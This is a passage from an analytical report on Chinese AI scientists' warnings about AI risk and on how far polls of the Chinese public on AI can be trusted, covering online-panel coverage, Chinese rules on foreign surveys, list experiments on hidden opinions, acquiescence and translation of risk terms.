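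**Zeng Yi**, the Yi Zeng of the strong AI survey, is the most explicit about slowing down. In February 2026 he discussed superintelligence with a commentator from People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. The state-run China Daily published excerpts in English as *Superintelligence development* (2026), in which he warns that even small differences between a superintelligence's goals and human values could lead to catastrophe. He doubts that human feedback on models' answers, today's main method of teaching them human values, would work on such a system. He thinks a superintelligence would ideally develop its own empathy and moral intuition.

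Zeng also calls for an international institution to coordinate AI governance, and for countries with advanced AI to prevent its reckless development. He would rather "slow down a bit" to make AI safe than risk irreversible harm. The Chinese state press published this recommendation in February, seven months before a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fear-mongering."

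### What prominent voices can and cannot show

Warnings from four scientists don't show how common their concern is. If China had 10,000 AI researchers and only 2% of them feared a catastrophe, there would still be 200 to quote. A writer who wanted to play down the danger could also find four who think it is fantasy. Even in Zeng and Sun's survey, 17 of the 61 experts with honours who answered the question saw no existential risk.

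Senior scientists also have more contact with foreign colleagues than the researchers who work for them, more invitations to speak about the future, and probably more freedom to depart from the usual position. Young engineers at Chinese AI companies have less reason to speak publicly, whatever they believe, so silence from other researchers is weak evidence that they are unconcerned.

The surveys and the statements are not independent either. Zeng ran the strong AI survey. Huang took part in the early discussions about it and helped contact the organisations that invited experts, including Huang's own academy. Zeng's Center also helped run the pause-letter survey. If this small circle knows an unusual number of people worried about AI, the same bias would affect both surveys, and its members' public statements would add little evidence.

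Prominent scientists also matter because they may influence policy. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that Zeng sits on a national committee on AI governance and has told the UN Security Council that advanced AI could cause human extinction. It also quotes Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, who told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". A few people in such positions could affect what the government does even if most researchers disagreed with them.

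### Conviction or positioning?

One reason to think the scientists mean what they say is that most of the remarks by Huang, Zhou and Zhang were in Chinese, on Chinese platforms or at events in China, and nobody promoted them abroad. The remarks therefore seem unlikely to have been meant to deceive foreigners about China's intentions. Huang's interest also dates from 2015, long before warnings about AI were fashionable. Singer and colleagues, who drew on dozens of interviews, judge that the experts behind China's new AI safety association, including Zeng and Yao, "appear genuinely concerned" about catastrophic risks.

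There are also reasons to doubt that these statements are sincere. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* suggests that some Chinese experts may speak about safety to be counted among the world's far-sighted thinkers, especially if their interest is recent and shallow. Careful speakers also avoid contradicting the Party, and a few may repeat a message from officials. Zhang is chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells protection for AI systems, so it benefits from fear of unsafe AI.

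Institutions also have something to gain. In 2024, several Chinese groups appeared to be competing to become the country's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues think the government backed the association that emerged mainly to take part in global discussions of AI. Officials may have had that motive even if every scientist involved was sincere.

Actions that require some sacrifice are better evidence of what people believe than their statements. By this standard, Zhou's record is fairly strong, because his laboratory devotes money and staff to safety research when it could have used them to build more capable models. Huang's record is mixed. He has worried about advanced AI for a decade, but his academy has done little about it. Signing the pause letter may not have been much of a sacrifice, since a pause in training the most advanced systems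 could have given Chinese developers time to catch up. Zeng is the hardest to judge because he has built much of his career on AI safety and ethics, as we would expect of someone who is deeply worried, but his standing now depends on the subject.

The two motives can coexist. Warnings about superintelligence made for positioning would still be evidence of attitudes in China if the scientist gained respect at home, because that can happen only if colleagues, officials or the public there value such warnings. Warnings meant to win invitations abroad would be evidence only of what foreigners want to hear.

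## Who is missing from the samples, and which questions cannot be asked?

The surveys of Chinese AI researchers reached small circles. Polls of the general public reach far more people but also leave out large groups. Ipsos treats its American sample as representative, but says its online sample in mainland China is more urban, more educated or more affluent than the population. The 47-point gap it found between the two countries on AI's benefits is therefore between the American public and this segment of the Chinese public.

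### How far the missing people could move the result

Suppose that Ipsos's panel speaks for 60% of Chinese adults, that 85% of those adults see more benefits than drawbacks in AI, and that only 40% of all other adults agree. The national figure would then be

0.60 × 85% + 0.40 × 40% = 67%.

This is 18 points below the published result. The 60% and the 40% are assumptions, but the calculation shows how large the coverage error would have to be to erase China's lead. If nobody outside the panel's 60% agreed, the national figure would still be 51%, well above the American 38%. China would fall to the American level only if the panel represented fewer than 45% of adults and nobody else agreed. It would fall to the 32-country average of 55% if only 10% of the people outside the panel's 60% agreed.

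Data on internet use give a rough idea of how many people an online panel could reach. The *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022), which Gallup carried out for the British safety charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, found that 76% of people in upper-middle-income countries, a group that included China, had used the internet in the past 30 days. If Ipsos's panel represented all of that 76%, and 40% of the rest agreed, the national figure would be 74%. But many internet users have little in common with panel members. For example, a retired farmer who uses a phone only for video calls counts as an internet user but is unlikely to join a survey panel.

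People who are offline tend to be older or less educated. Worldwide, 46% of people aged 65 and over and 38% of those with no more than primary education had been online in the past month, compared with 94% of those who had studied beyond secondary school.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* warns that online samples, such as those in Gillespie and colleagues' University of Melbourne study, can overrepresent young, urban and educated people in emerging economies. It adds that Gillespie and colleagues still found differences between countries after controlling for age and education, which roughly means comparing a 30-year-old graduate in Chengdu with one in Chicago. A surplus of young graduates is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap between China and the United States.

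Internet panel members differ from other people in more than age and education. In its 2025 survey of 25 countries, Pew Research Center found that people who use the internet almost constantly were more likely than others to be mainly excited about AI. Such people are probably common in these panels.

### A poll that interviewed people in person

The World Risk Poll is the best check on the online surveys because its first wave, in 2019, included more than 3,700 face-to-face interviews in China, so people without internet access could take part. The poll, which reached 154,195 people in 142 countries, asked whether "machines or robots that can think and make decisions, often known as artificial intelligence" would mostly help or mostly harm people in the respondent's country over the next 20 years.

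Only 9% of Chinese respondents answered "mostly harm". The poll's report concluded that enthusiasm for AI "runs highest in China", and Vision of Humanity's *Lloyd's Register World Risk Poll Snapshot* described a population "very ready to welcome" the technology. Oxford Internet Institute's *Global public opinion split on benefits of AI finds new Oxford study* reports on an analysis of the same data by Lisa-Maria Neudert, Aleksi Knuutila and Philip Howard. According to The Next Web's *Study reveals big regional divides in views on AI risks*, they found 47% of people in North America expected mostly harm, compared with 11% in East Asia. They counted Latin America separately, so most people in the North American region are American.

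A low share of respondents expecting harm doesn't necessarily mean enthusiasm. In *Artificial Challenged Intelligence*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter on Chinese writing about AI, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding responded to Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence who had contrasted Chinese optimism with American fear based on travellers' reports. Ding found two problems with using the poll to support that contrast.

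The pollsters did not interview in Xinjiang or Tibet, which together hold about 5% of China's population. In addition, 20% of the Chinese sample answered "don't know", while very few Americans did. Ding cites earlier research showing that willingness to admit not knowing varies between cultures, which makes comparisons between countries unreliable. If Americans without a firm view tend to guess while Chinese respondents without one say so, the poll will record a larger share of Americans on both sides of the question.

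The harm figures can be used to test how much either problem could matter. Leaving out the "don't know" answers raises the Chinese share to 9 / 80, or 11%. A harsher test is to count all the "don't know" answers as "mostly harm" and assume that everyone in the two excluded regions would also have answered "mostly harm".

| How the missing answers are treated | Share expecting mostly harm |
|---|---|
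| China, as published | 9% |
| China, without "don't know" | 11% |
| China, every "don't know" counted as harm | 29% |
| China, everyone in Xinjiang and Tibet also counted as harm | 33% |
| North America, as published | 47% |

Even under the least favorable assumptions, the share of people in China who expected AI to do mostly harm stays 14 percentage points below the North American share. The finding that few people in China held this view is therefore solid, at least as an account of what they told interviewers.

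The claim of enthusiasm is weaker. With 9% expecting harm and 20% unsure, at most 71% can have answered "mostly help", and the share was lower if anyone gave another answer, such as "neither". Dropping the "don't know" answers, as is usual, would raise that ceiling to 89% (71/80) and make China look keener on AI than the full sample does.

Ding also points to surveys that give a different picture of both countries. In a poll by Gallup and Northeastern University, 77% of Americans were positive about AI's effect on work and life over the next ten years, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Americans have been conditioned to fear it. When Kostka and others asked about facial recognition, 17% of Chinese respondents supported its use by private companies, compared with 30% of Americans. Ding ended up unsure whether the Chinese public was more optimistic. The 2019 data justify more confidence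 on the narrower question of who expected harm.

### The 2021 wave and the undecided

The second wave of the World Risk Poll covered 125,911 people in 121 countries and territories in 2021. Lloyd's Register Foundation reports the main results by region. Eastern Asia was again the most optimistic, with 57% expecting AI to mostly help and 13% expecting it to mostly harm, compared with 39% and 28% worldwide. Most people in the region live in China, so these figures should be close to Chinese opinion if the pollsters interviewed there that year and weighted each country by population. If they did, Chinese opinion had changed little since 2019.

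In Eastern Asia, 57% of people expected AI to mostly help, far below the 78% of Chinese respondents who told Ipsos in 2022 that AI had more benefits than drawbacks. But only 13% expected AI to mostly harm, and the other 30% did not choose either side. Among those who chose a side, 81% expected AI to mostly help, which is close to the Ipsos figure. The comparison is rough because the questions differ and the region includes Japan and South Korea, but it suggests that the people online panels miss are more often undecided than opposed.

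That would change the meaning of the 67% in the worked example. If only 40% of the people outside the panel see more benefits than drawbacks, the other 60% don't necessarily think AI is harmful, since many may have no view of a technology they have barely heard of. Correcting the coverage error would then lower the estimate of China's enthusiasm without revealing a large group of worried citizens.

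The 2021 results also show that coverage error can reverse a ranking. Nigeria, Egypt and India were among the countries most favourable to AI in the Melbourne study. In the World Risk Poll, people in Central and Western Africa, Northern Africa and Southern Asia were more likely to expect harm from AI than help. Only 27% of people in Central and Western Africa and 31% in Southern Asia had used the internet in the past month, so an online survey would have missed most of them. Stanford HAI notes that the Nigerian respondents in the Melbourne study were disproportionately urban and well educated.

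Timing and wording could explain some of this reversal, since one survey came before ChatGPT and asked about people in the respondent's country, while the other came after it and asked about the respondent personally. But favourable opinion in Nigeria may also be found mainly among the minority who are online, whereas Eastern Asia, which includes China, scored highest even in a poll that included people offline.

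In the 2021 poll, most people in Eastern Asia expected AI to help their country. But in every country polled, including those in Eastern Asia, at most 45% said they would feel safe in a car with no human driver.

### Questions with no Chinese answers

Some questions have no published Chinese result. The 2026 Ipsos survey has no published results for China on using AI for national defence or on political advertisements made with AI. China is also missing from the chart of the 2025 Ipsos results on trust in government to regulate AI, although Ipsos gave Stanford HAI other Chinese data from that year.

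Neither Ipsos nor Stanford HAI explains these gaps. Ipsos may never have asked Chinese respondents these questions, or it may have asked them and left out the answers. Political sensitivity is only one possible reason, since a question about political advertisements would make little sense in a country where parties do not compete for power in national elections.

The missing Chinese result on trust in government is the most serious gap in the evidence on whether China dismisses AI risk. Across the countries surveyed, 54% trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, with national figures ranging from 31% in the United States to 81% in Singapore. A Chinese figure would help to distinguish people who are calm because they see no danger from people who see one but expect the authorities to deal with it. The nearest substitute is the Melbourne study's question about current safeguards,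 which doesn't cover trust in the government to respond to new dangers.

China is also missing from a 19-country Ipsos and Google poll in which people chose between advancing science and medicine through AI and protecting industries through regulation. The Chinese surveys on regulation did not include this kind of tradeoff.

### China's place in Pew's surveys

Pew Research Center's international surveys would avoid many of the problems of online panels, but its 2025 survey of 25 countries did not include China. Pew does not explain why in its description of its methods. Outside the United States, it interviewed 28,333 adults by telephone in 13 countries, in person in ten, including India, Indonesia and Nigeria, and through a randomly recruited panel in Australia.

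Pew asked people outside China whether they trusted China to regulate AI effectively. A median of 27% did, compared with 37% for the United States and 53% for the European Union. Most people trusted their own country to do so, including 89% of Indians and 74% of Indonesians, but there is no matching figure for people in China.

*Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports on the next survey, which covered 37 countries. According to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026), Pew questioned more than 50,000 people between February and June 2026 and again asked about trust in China as a regulator. In seven middle-income countries, the median share who trusted China was 43%, compared with 35% for the United States. The News International names 14 places where Pew interviewed people, and none is in mainland China.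 China was probably absent again, but the list does not cover all 37 countries.

### What Chinese law requires of foreign pollsters

A foreign organisation that wants to survey people in China needs a licensed Chinese intermediary and, for many topics, advance permission. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Measures for the Administration of Foreign-related Investigation* (2004) sets out the basic rules. They apply to any survey that a foreign organisation or individual commissions, funds or helps to conduct, and to any whose results will go to one.

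The Measures divide surveys into two kinds. Market research collects information about the performance and prospects of goods and commercial services. Social surveys collect other information about society through questionnaires, interviews or observation. Both require a licensed agency, and a licence lasts three years. To get one, a research firm must have carried out at least three projects or earned at least 300,000 yuan (about $42,000) from surveys in the previous year, and must have no record of a serious offence in the past two years. A foreign organisation's office in China can obtain a licence to study the market for its own products, but it may not conduct social surveys.

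The agency must also apply for approval of each social survey project. It submits its contract with the foreign client, the questionnaire, and a plan that describes the purpose, method and respondents. Applications for national and multi-province surveys go to the National Bureau of Statistics, and those for surveys within one province go to the provincial authority. Officials have 20 working days to decide and can take 10 more. The agency must apply again to change an approved project, and the first page of the questionnaire must show the licence number, the approving body and the approval number.

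Officials still apply these rules. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *行政许可事项实施规范*, instructions for handling applications, repeats the requirement to submit the questionnaire and provides for spot checks on agencies that have run social surveys. It does not require expert review or public notice of an application, so a refusal may leave no public record. In June 2025, the Chongqing Municipal Bureau of Statistics' *重庆市统计行政许可、行政检查裁量权实施规范*, which governs city officials' discretion over licences and inspections, cited the 2004 Measures as one of its legal bases.

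Article 7 prohibits surveys that may lead to consequences including harm to national security, disclosure of state secrets, and the "undermining of social stability or harm to the public interest". No article bans questions about AI catastrophe, but these phrases give officials wide discretion. A question about military AI could involve the first two. A question about whether AI might destroy humanity would violate the third only if an official thought asking it could cause unrest.

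The fines are small. An agency that runs a non-profit social survey without approval, or changes an approved one, faces a fine of 500 to 1,000 yuan ($70 to $140). The maximum for commercial work is 30,000 yuan. Criminal charges are possible if the conduct is a crime. But for a company that depends on its licence, a record of serious offences may be a greater threat than the fine.

### How much the rules explain

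The legal distinction between market research and social surveys might explain the pattern of missing answers. Ipsos's best-known questions, about "products and services using artificial intelligence", sound like market research, while questions about trust in government and national defence clearly belong to social surveys. If the questions are classified this way, Ipsos could ask the first group with a licence alone but would need approval for the second.

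Some published Chinese data do not fit this pattern. Ipsos has published Chinese answers on whether AI will replace people's jobs and improve the job market, which are questions as much about society as about any product. The Melbourne researchers, who also work outside China, published Chinese opinions on whether existing safeguards are sufficient. Either such questions can get approval or officials treat them as market research, and the public record does not show which. No source ties the omissions in the Ipsos data, or China's absence from Pew's surveys, to the Measures.

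The rules probably delay foreign pollsters more than they prevent them from asking any particular question about AI. A company running the same questionnaire in 30 countries has to finalize the Chinese version early, and a late addition could delay the Chinese part of the survey by another month. The Chinese groups behind the 2023 pause-letter survey had their answers within a week, when an agency working for a foreign client could still have been waiting for permission.

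Purely domestic surveys fall outside the Measures unless their organisers plan to give the results to a foreign organisation or individual. Zeng and Sun asked whether strong AI threatened human existence, and Corvino and Li asked students about extinction without seeking official approval. So researchers in China can ask about catastrophic risk, at least on a small scale. No survey has put the question to a random sample of the whole population, including people who never go online. The rules on foreign pollsters do not explain why no Chinese institution has published such a survey.

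## Do the answers reflect what respondents believe?

Even a poll that covered all of China would be misleading if many respondents hid their views. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for telling the public or a pollster something different from what one privately believes. About 90% of people in China tell pollsters they support the Communist Party, and political scientists disagree about how many of them mean it. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether people in China answer questions about AI honestly, so the research on political support is the best available guide.

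### How a list experiment works

The usual tool is the list experiment, which estimates a sensitive opinion by asking people how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. Suppose a pollster shows 1,000 people three harmless statements about food, travel and sleep. Another 1,000 people, chosen at random, see the same three statements plus a fourth: "AI has more benefits than drawbacks." If the first group agrees with 1.60 statements on average and the second with 2.25, the fourth statement accounts for the difference of 0.65, so about 65% of people agree with it. If 85% of the same population agreed when asked directly, about 20 percentage points of that support would be misreporting.

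A respondent who answers "none" gets no protection, because that answer shows they rejected the fourth statement too. Researchers therefore choose the harmless statements so that few people will reject all of them or accept all of them.

List experiments are also imprecise. Only half the sample sees the sensitive statement, and people's opinions about food and sleep add noise. With 1,000 people, about as many as in Ipsos's Chinese sample, a typical list experiment has a margin of error of about 11 points, compared with 3 for a direct question. *Errata*, a set of corrections to a 2020 meta-analysis of list experiments, calculates that at this sample size, the direct question has to be off by more than 5.6 points before a list experiment can be expected to get closer to the truth.

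### What list experiments have found in China

Nicholson and Huang (2022), in *Making the List*, surveyed 1,602 internet users in China between April and June 2018. A control group saw a list of neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users, and the police, and said how many of the four they trusted. Two other groups saw the same list with either the central government or their local government added. Everyone also answered direct questions about both levels of government. A separate pair of lists covered the removal of the presidential term limit in March 2018.

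They compare their results with three earlier list experiments. Wenfang Tang included one in a face-to-face national survey in 2012–13 and found that people overstated their trust in the central government by only 4 points. In two studies with online samples, list experiments found much more distrust of national leaders or the central government than direct questions did, by 28 points in Li, Shi and Zhu (2018) and 25 points in Robinson and Tannenberg (2019).

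A team at the University of Southern California found the largest gaps since then. They surveyed about 2,000 people online in June 2020 and another 2,000 that November, with quotas to match the 2010 census on age, gender, income and province. They first asked people directly about their support for the government, then asked the same questions again as list experiments.

| Experiment | Opinion | Asked directly | List experiment | Gap in points |
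|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang, 2012–13 | Trusts the central government | 92% | 88% | 4 |
| Nicholson and Huang, 2018 | Trusts the central government | 90.4% | 76.7% | 13.7 |
| Nicholson and Huang, 2018 | Trusts the local government | 72.3% | 67% | 5.3 |
| Nicholson and Huang, 2018 | Supports removing the term limit | 59.6% | 37% | 22.6 |
| California team, June 2020 | Supports Xi Jinping's leadership | 94% | 65–70% | 24–29 |
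| California team, June 2020 | Government works for the people | 91% | About 65% | About 26 |
| California team, June 2020 | China's system of government is best | 86% | Just over 50% | About 35 |

The California team reports an average overstatement of 28.5 points in one place and 25.5 in another. The individual gaps fit 28.5 better.

The researchers draw different conclusions from these numbers. Nicholson and Huang think most of the trust in the central government is genuine, since about three quarters of people still express it when they can hide their answer. They add that people who would not back the end of term limits can evidently disagree with the government. The California team estimates real support for the Party at 50% to 70% and considers even this an upper limit, because people who fear online surveillance may not trust a list either. They want scholars to stop using direct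 questions to measure public opinion in China.

Some of the disagreement may come from how the studies were designed. The California team objects that some of Tang's harmless statements were easy to check, such as attending a sports match every week, and that interviewers have seen respondents count items on their fingers. Robinson and Tannenberg's sample was unusually young, affluent, educated and urban. People may also have become more guarded between 2012 and 2020, and a question that names Xi is more direct than one about "the central government".

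Chance also affects these estimates. Nicholson and Huang's list estimate of trust in local government is 67%, but its 95% confidence interval extends below 50%, so the margin of error is at least 17 points. The true gap for local government could therefore be zero or more than 20 points, so the difference between the local and central gaps is weak evidence that people fear one level of government more than the other.

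*In Government We Trust*, by Huang, Intawan and Nicholson, instead used a test of automatic reactions, which measures how quickly people link a word such as "government" with good or bad words. It found that people in China intuitively trusted government, but that this trust was unrelated to the trust they reported. The California team doubts that such tests solve the problem, because a person who has learned to fear the state may also have learned to link it quickly with good words.

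### Why list experiments may exaggerate

Research in Russia suggests that much of a gap between direct and list estimates can come from the list format itself. *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023) reports that in January 2015, 86% of Russians supported Vladimir Putin when asked directly and 81% did in a list experiment, a difference small enough to be chance. When the researchers repeated the work in 2020 and 2021, the list estimates were between 9 and 23 points lower than the direct ones. The wider gap made it look as though Russians had become much more afraid to criticise Putin.

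The researchers then ran the same kind of experiment on figures whom Russians had no obvious reason to fear criticising. In the list format, support fell from 56% to 34% for Fidel Castro, the late Cuban leader, and from 61% to 39% for Leonid Brezhnev, who led the Soviet Union until 1982. Frye and colleagues attribute these drops to artificial deflation, a tendency to undercount items as a list gets longer. If fear were the explanation, Russians would have to be about as nervous about disowning Castro as about disowning Putin, yet feel free to discuss the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny, whose support was about the same in both formats. The researchers think Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested.

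The drops were even larger when the lists contained statements instead of politicians' names. In June 2022, support for Castro was 31 points lower in such a list than in a direct question. The California team also used lists of statements in China and found an average gap of 28.5 points, slightly smaller than Castro's. Neither that team nor Nicholson and Huang describe a placebo test like the one with Castro, so deflation could explain much of what they found.

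Deflation can't easily account for all of the gap between direct and list answers. When the California team asked people unwilling to protest for their reasons, only 8% said they feared the consequences. In the list experiment, nearly 40% of respondents agreed that fear kept them from protesting. Deflation makes list estimates too low, but this one was much higher than the direct answer.

Careless answers could push estimates up or down towards 50%. A person who picks a number at random will average 1.5 on a list of three statements and 2 on a list of four, and the difference of 0.5 translates to an estimate of 50%. But random answers could lower Xi's support from 94% to about 67% only if roughly six in ten respondents gave them. The results also changed little when the team excluded people who seemed inattentive. Some people in China probably hide their political views from pollsters, but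 the experiments leave wide uncertainty about how many.

### Is AI a sensitive subject?

Respondents are likely to change an answer out of fear only if they think the authorities could see it, know which answer the authorities would prefer, and expect some harm from giving a different one. Surveys about AI meet some of these conditions better than others.

People in China have good reason to think that someone could trace their online answers, and the students at Peking and Tsinghua had to give their WeChat IDs to be paid. People in China also know that the government wants AI to succeed. In a New York Times article quoted by New Savanna, Vivian Wang describes an official plan for AI to reach more than 70% of Chinese society by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Wang also reports that censors removed posts about crashes involving self-driving vehicles, and that state media compared worries about taxi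 drivers' jobs to the Luddite movement.

The censorship is weaker evidence than it seems that doubts about AI are treated as disloyal. In a collection of 28 million censored Chinese articles, most had nothing to do with politically threatening subjects. A post about a car crash may have been deleted because officials or a company wanted to avoid embarrassment.

The politically preferred answer is also less obvious for questions about AI than for questions about the Party. Xi has warned that China must not let AI "spiral out of control", and the minister of state security published an essay on its risks in September 2026. A respondent who says AI could escape human control is therefore repeating a concern that officials have voiced. Wang also mentions a Chinese feminist group that publicly criticised the spread of tutorials for making sexually explicit deepfakes.

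Mockery of AI has also circulated widely. In 2021, ChinAI translated an article by a humour blogger with more than 30 million followers. The article, which had more than 100,000 views on WeChat, played on the Chinese word for AI to suggest that the technology was stupid. It also joked about surveillance, including a public display that had identified a face in a bus advertisement as a suspected lawbreaker.

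Respondents gave many unflattering answers about AI. About half of Chinese workers told Ipsos that AI would probably take their job. The students in Beijing ranked surveillance and loss of privacy as their greatest concern about AI, though this is perhaps the risk that most directly implies criticism of the state. Such answers would be surprising if people felt they had to praise AI.

In a list experiment in Beijing, Dai (2014) found that people censored themselves more on some issues than on others. Self-censorship probably also varies between questions about AI. A question about useful products should carry little risk for respondents, but asking whether the government can be trusted to control AI is close to asking about the government itself. If people give guarded answers to the second question, a pollster could overestimate how many are unworried about AI because they trust the state.

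Respondents may also adjust their answers for reasons other than fear. Nicholson and Huang found that people who try harder to make a good impression were more likely to overstate their trust in the central government. Respondents could similarly overstate their approval of AI to seem modern or well informed.

The errors can go in both directions. On a question about loss of control, some people might hide their worry because the state promotes AI, while others might exaggerate theirs because officials have warned about the risk. If 10% of respondents hid their worry and another 10% exaggerated it, the direct question and the list experiment would give the same average, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that everyone had answered honestly.

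### How much misreporting it would take

In China, 85% of respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI, 47 points above the American figure of 38%. The Chinese figure would fall to the American one only if 55% of the Chinese respondents who agreed had misreported their views. The table shows what the 85% would be if people overstated their approval of AI by as much as they overstate political support.

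| Assumed overstatement | Points | Chinese share seeing more benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the central government (Tang) | 4 | 81% |
| Trust in the central government (Nicholson and Huang) | 13.7 | 71% |
| Average of 21 studies in authoritarian settings (*Errata*) | 14.2 | 71% |
| Support for removing the term limit (Nicholson and Huang) | 22.6 | 62% |
| Average support for the government (California team) | 28.5 | 57% |
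| Enough to match the United States | 47 | 38% |

Even an overstatement as large as the California team's average would leave China 19 points ahead of the United States. For that lead to disappear, more than half of the Chinese respondents who agreed on AI would have to be misreporting. In the team's most extreme case, on whether China's system of government is best, about four in ten of those who agreed when asked directly did not do so in the list experiment. China's lead over the 32-country average of 55% is less secure, because an overstatement of 28.5 points would almost eliminate it.

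The comparison is only a rough guide. Criticising Xi is much more dangerous than criticising a chatbot, and artificial deflation may have widened the political gaps, so the true figure for AI could be far smaller than 28.5. But the political experiments could understate the problem if people gave safe answers even in the list format. Nicholson and Huang found more overstatement among people with high incomes, who are common in online panels. The calculation also assumes that Americans say what they think about AI, which may not be entirely true.

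It would take much less misreporting to erase China's relative calm about AI than its enthusiasm. If 10% of the Chinese sample had hidden their nervousness, the true share who were nervous would be 50%, the 32-country average, rather than the reported 40%. That 10-point difference is larger than the 3.5 points by which people underreport sensitive views and behaviour on average, according to *Errata*, but smaller than the average overstatement of political support in authoritarian countries. To match the United States, 24% of the sample, or 40% of those who did not say they were nervous, would have to have hidden their nervousness.

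Critics can also choose a neutral answer. Nicholson and Huang found that among people who said they neither supported nor opposed removing the term limit, only 44% supported it in the list experiment. In the Melbourne study, 21% of Chinese respondents said the benefits and risks of AI were about equal. If 56% of them actually thought the risks were greater, matching the share of neutral respondents who did not support removing the term limit in the list experiment, the share of Chinese respondents holding that view would rise from 10% to about 22%. That would still be below the 32% across all 47 countries.

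### Agreeing out of habit

People can also give misleading answers without hiding anything. Ipsos asked respondents whether they agreed with statements, so acquiescence, the habit of agreeing, could have inflated its results.

The question about nervousness limits how large the effect could be. Anyone who agreed with everything must have agreed that AI made them nervous, and only 40% of the Chinese sample did. Suppose that all of them were agreeing out of habit. Removing them from both sides leaves 45 favourable answers among the other 60% of the sample:

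(85 − 40) / (100 − 40) = 75%.

The same correction could only lower the American figure of 38%, because everyone it removes had agreed. The gap between the two countries would then be at least 37 points.

This limit covers only people who agree with everything, but a milder tendency to agree could affect some statements more than others. If 30% of respondents had no real view about AI's benefits, and 80% of them agreed when they might otherwise have split evenly, the result would be nine points higher. Those same people might know that AI did not make them nervous, so the 40% figure would not reveal the problem.

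Another check is to compare two statements within each country. If a habit of agreeing adds the same number of points to excitement and nervousness, subtracting nervousness from excitement removes its effect. The difference is 83 − 40, or +43, for China and 33 − 64, or −31, for the United States. Such a habit could not explain why the two differences have opposite signs.

The best evidence comes from the Melbourne study and the 2019 World Risk Poll. Their questions did not ask respondents whether they agreed with a statement, and both surveys still found the public more favourable towards AI in China than in North America. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements, may have raised China's 85%, but it did not create the difference between the countries.

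People also differ in whether they prefer the ends or the middle of a scale, and researchers have often found that East Asian respondents choose the middle more than North Americans do. If the Chinese respondents in the Melbourne study did this, they would have seemed less enthusiastic about AI than they were. But a single East Asian response style cannot explain China's results, because Japanese respondents had some of the lowest rates of agreement in the Ipsos survey.

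### Translation

Even honest, careful answers are hard to compare if the questions mean different things in different languages. Pollsters could translate both "more benefits than drawbacks" and "more good than harm" as 利大于弊 (*li da yu bi*), although "drawbacks" sounds milder than "harm" in English. Two different English questions would then be the same question in Chinese.

Terms from the debate about AI risk are harder to translate. In English, "transformative AI" usually means AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. A literal Chinese translation, 变革性人工智能, includes a word that can also mean "reform". Someone who had never read about AI risk might think of better hospitals or more efficient offices, and a favourable answer would then be weak evidence of how they view AI powerful enough to transform society.

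The Chinese word for "loss of control", 失控 (*shikong*), is also an everyday word for what happens when a driver loses control of a car. A respondent who agrees that AI might go out of control could be thinking of a faulty robot or a self-driving taxi. The term for "existential risk", 生存风险 (*shengcun fengxian*), literally means "survival risk" and can also refer to the survival of a business. Pollsters could avoid most of this confusion by describing the event, for example by asking whether AI might cause the death of most people on Earth.

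Researchers often check a translation by having a second translator put the Chinese questions back into English. This catches mistakes, but a word can translate back correctly and still sound more positive or less serious in one language. Researchers can learn more by comparing people's answers to several related questions. *Developing and Validating the Chinese Version of the Attitudes Toward Large Language* does this with 576 Chinese users of language models, on scales that each contain two items about acceptance and three about fear. The answers formed two separate factors, as the researchers expected. This supports measuring acceptance and fear separately in Chinese, but it does not establish that the same score represents equally strong fear in Chinese and in English.

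## Why might Chinese respondents be more optimistic about AI?

Coverage error, guarded answers and translation could explain part of the gap in optimism between Chinese and American respondents, but probably not all of it. Journalists and researchers have proposed at least five explanations for the rest. Some imply that people in China see little danger in AI, while others could be true even if most people there thought AI could cause a catastrophe.

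### Economic experience

In the 2026 Ipsos survey, 77% of Chinese respondents expected AI to improve their country's economy, compared with an average of 32% across the countries surveyed. This 45-point lead is larger than China's 30-point lead on whether AI has more benefits than drawbacks. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that Americans were more likely than people in any of the other 31 countries to expect AI to make their economy worse, and describes similar pessimism in other English-speaking countries. Factors specific to China therefore cannot explain the whole gap between China and the United States.

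Wei attributes the difference between young people in the two countries to their economic outlooks and job prospects. Scholars, investors and entrepreneurs interviewed for The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) said that China had modernised so fast that many people there were used to sweeping change and associated it with technology. The technology writer Afra Wang gave the example of her grandmother, who once walked five hours to buy a clock and now shops on a smartphone while delivery drones fly overhead. According to Asterisk's *China's Last Bus*, the country had no high-speed railway in 2003 and 50,000 kilometres of it in 2025. An article on 凤凰网 points out that Americans' recent experience of technology has included disputes over teenagers' use of social media, false information and the power of large companies.

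The explanation based on rapid economic growth fits the favourable results from Indonesia, India and other emerging economies. It fits less well with South Korea, which also became rich within a lifetime but where only 49% of respondents in the Melbourne study thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks. The timing fits poorly too, because the share of Chinese respondents who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose from 78% in 2022 to 85% in 2026, even though China's growth has slowed and youth unemployment is close to 17%. If economic experience is the cause, it must be the memory of several decades of growth rather than people's current prospects.

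The 77% who expected AI to improve the economy are also weaker evidence than they seem. People who already like AI will tend to say that it will help the economy, so the two views may go together without either causing the other. People can also expect AI to help the economy without expecting to benefit themselves. Only 55% of Chinese respondents expected AI to improve the job market, so at least 22% expected a stronger economy but not a better job market.

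### Confidence that the state will restrain companies

A Bloomberg analysis, summarised in an article on 凤凰网, attributed the difference in optimism to whether people expect to share in AI's gains and whether they think technology companies obey the government. It rejected the idea that people in China fail to see AI's risks. Americans may doubt that their government can restrain large companies in time, especially when executives, investors and officials move between the same jobs.

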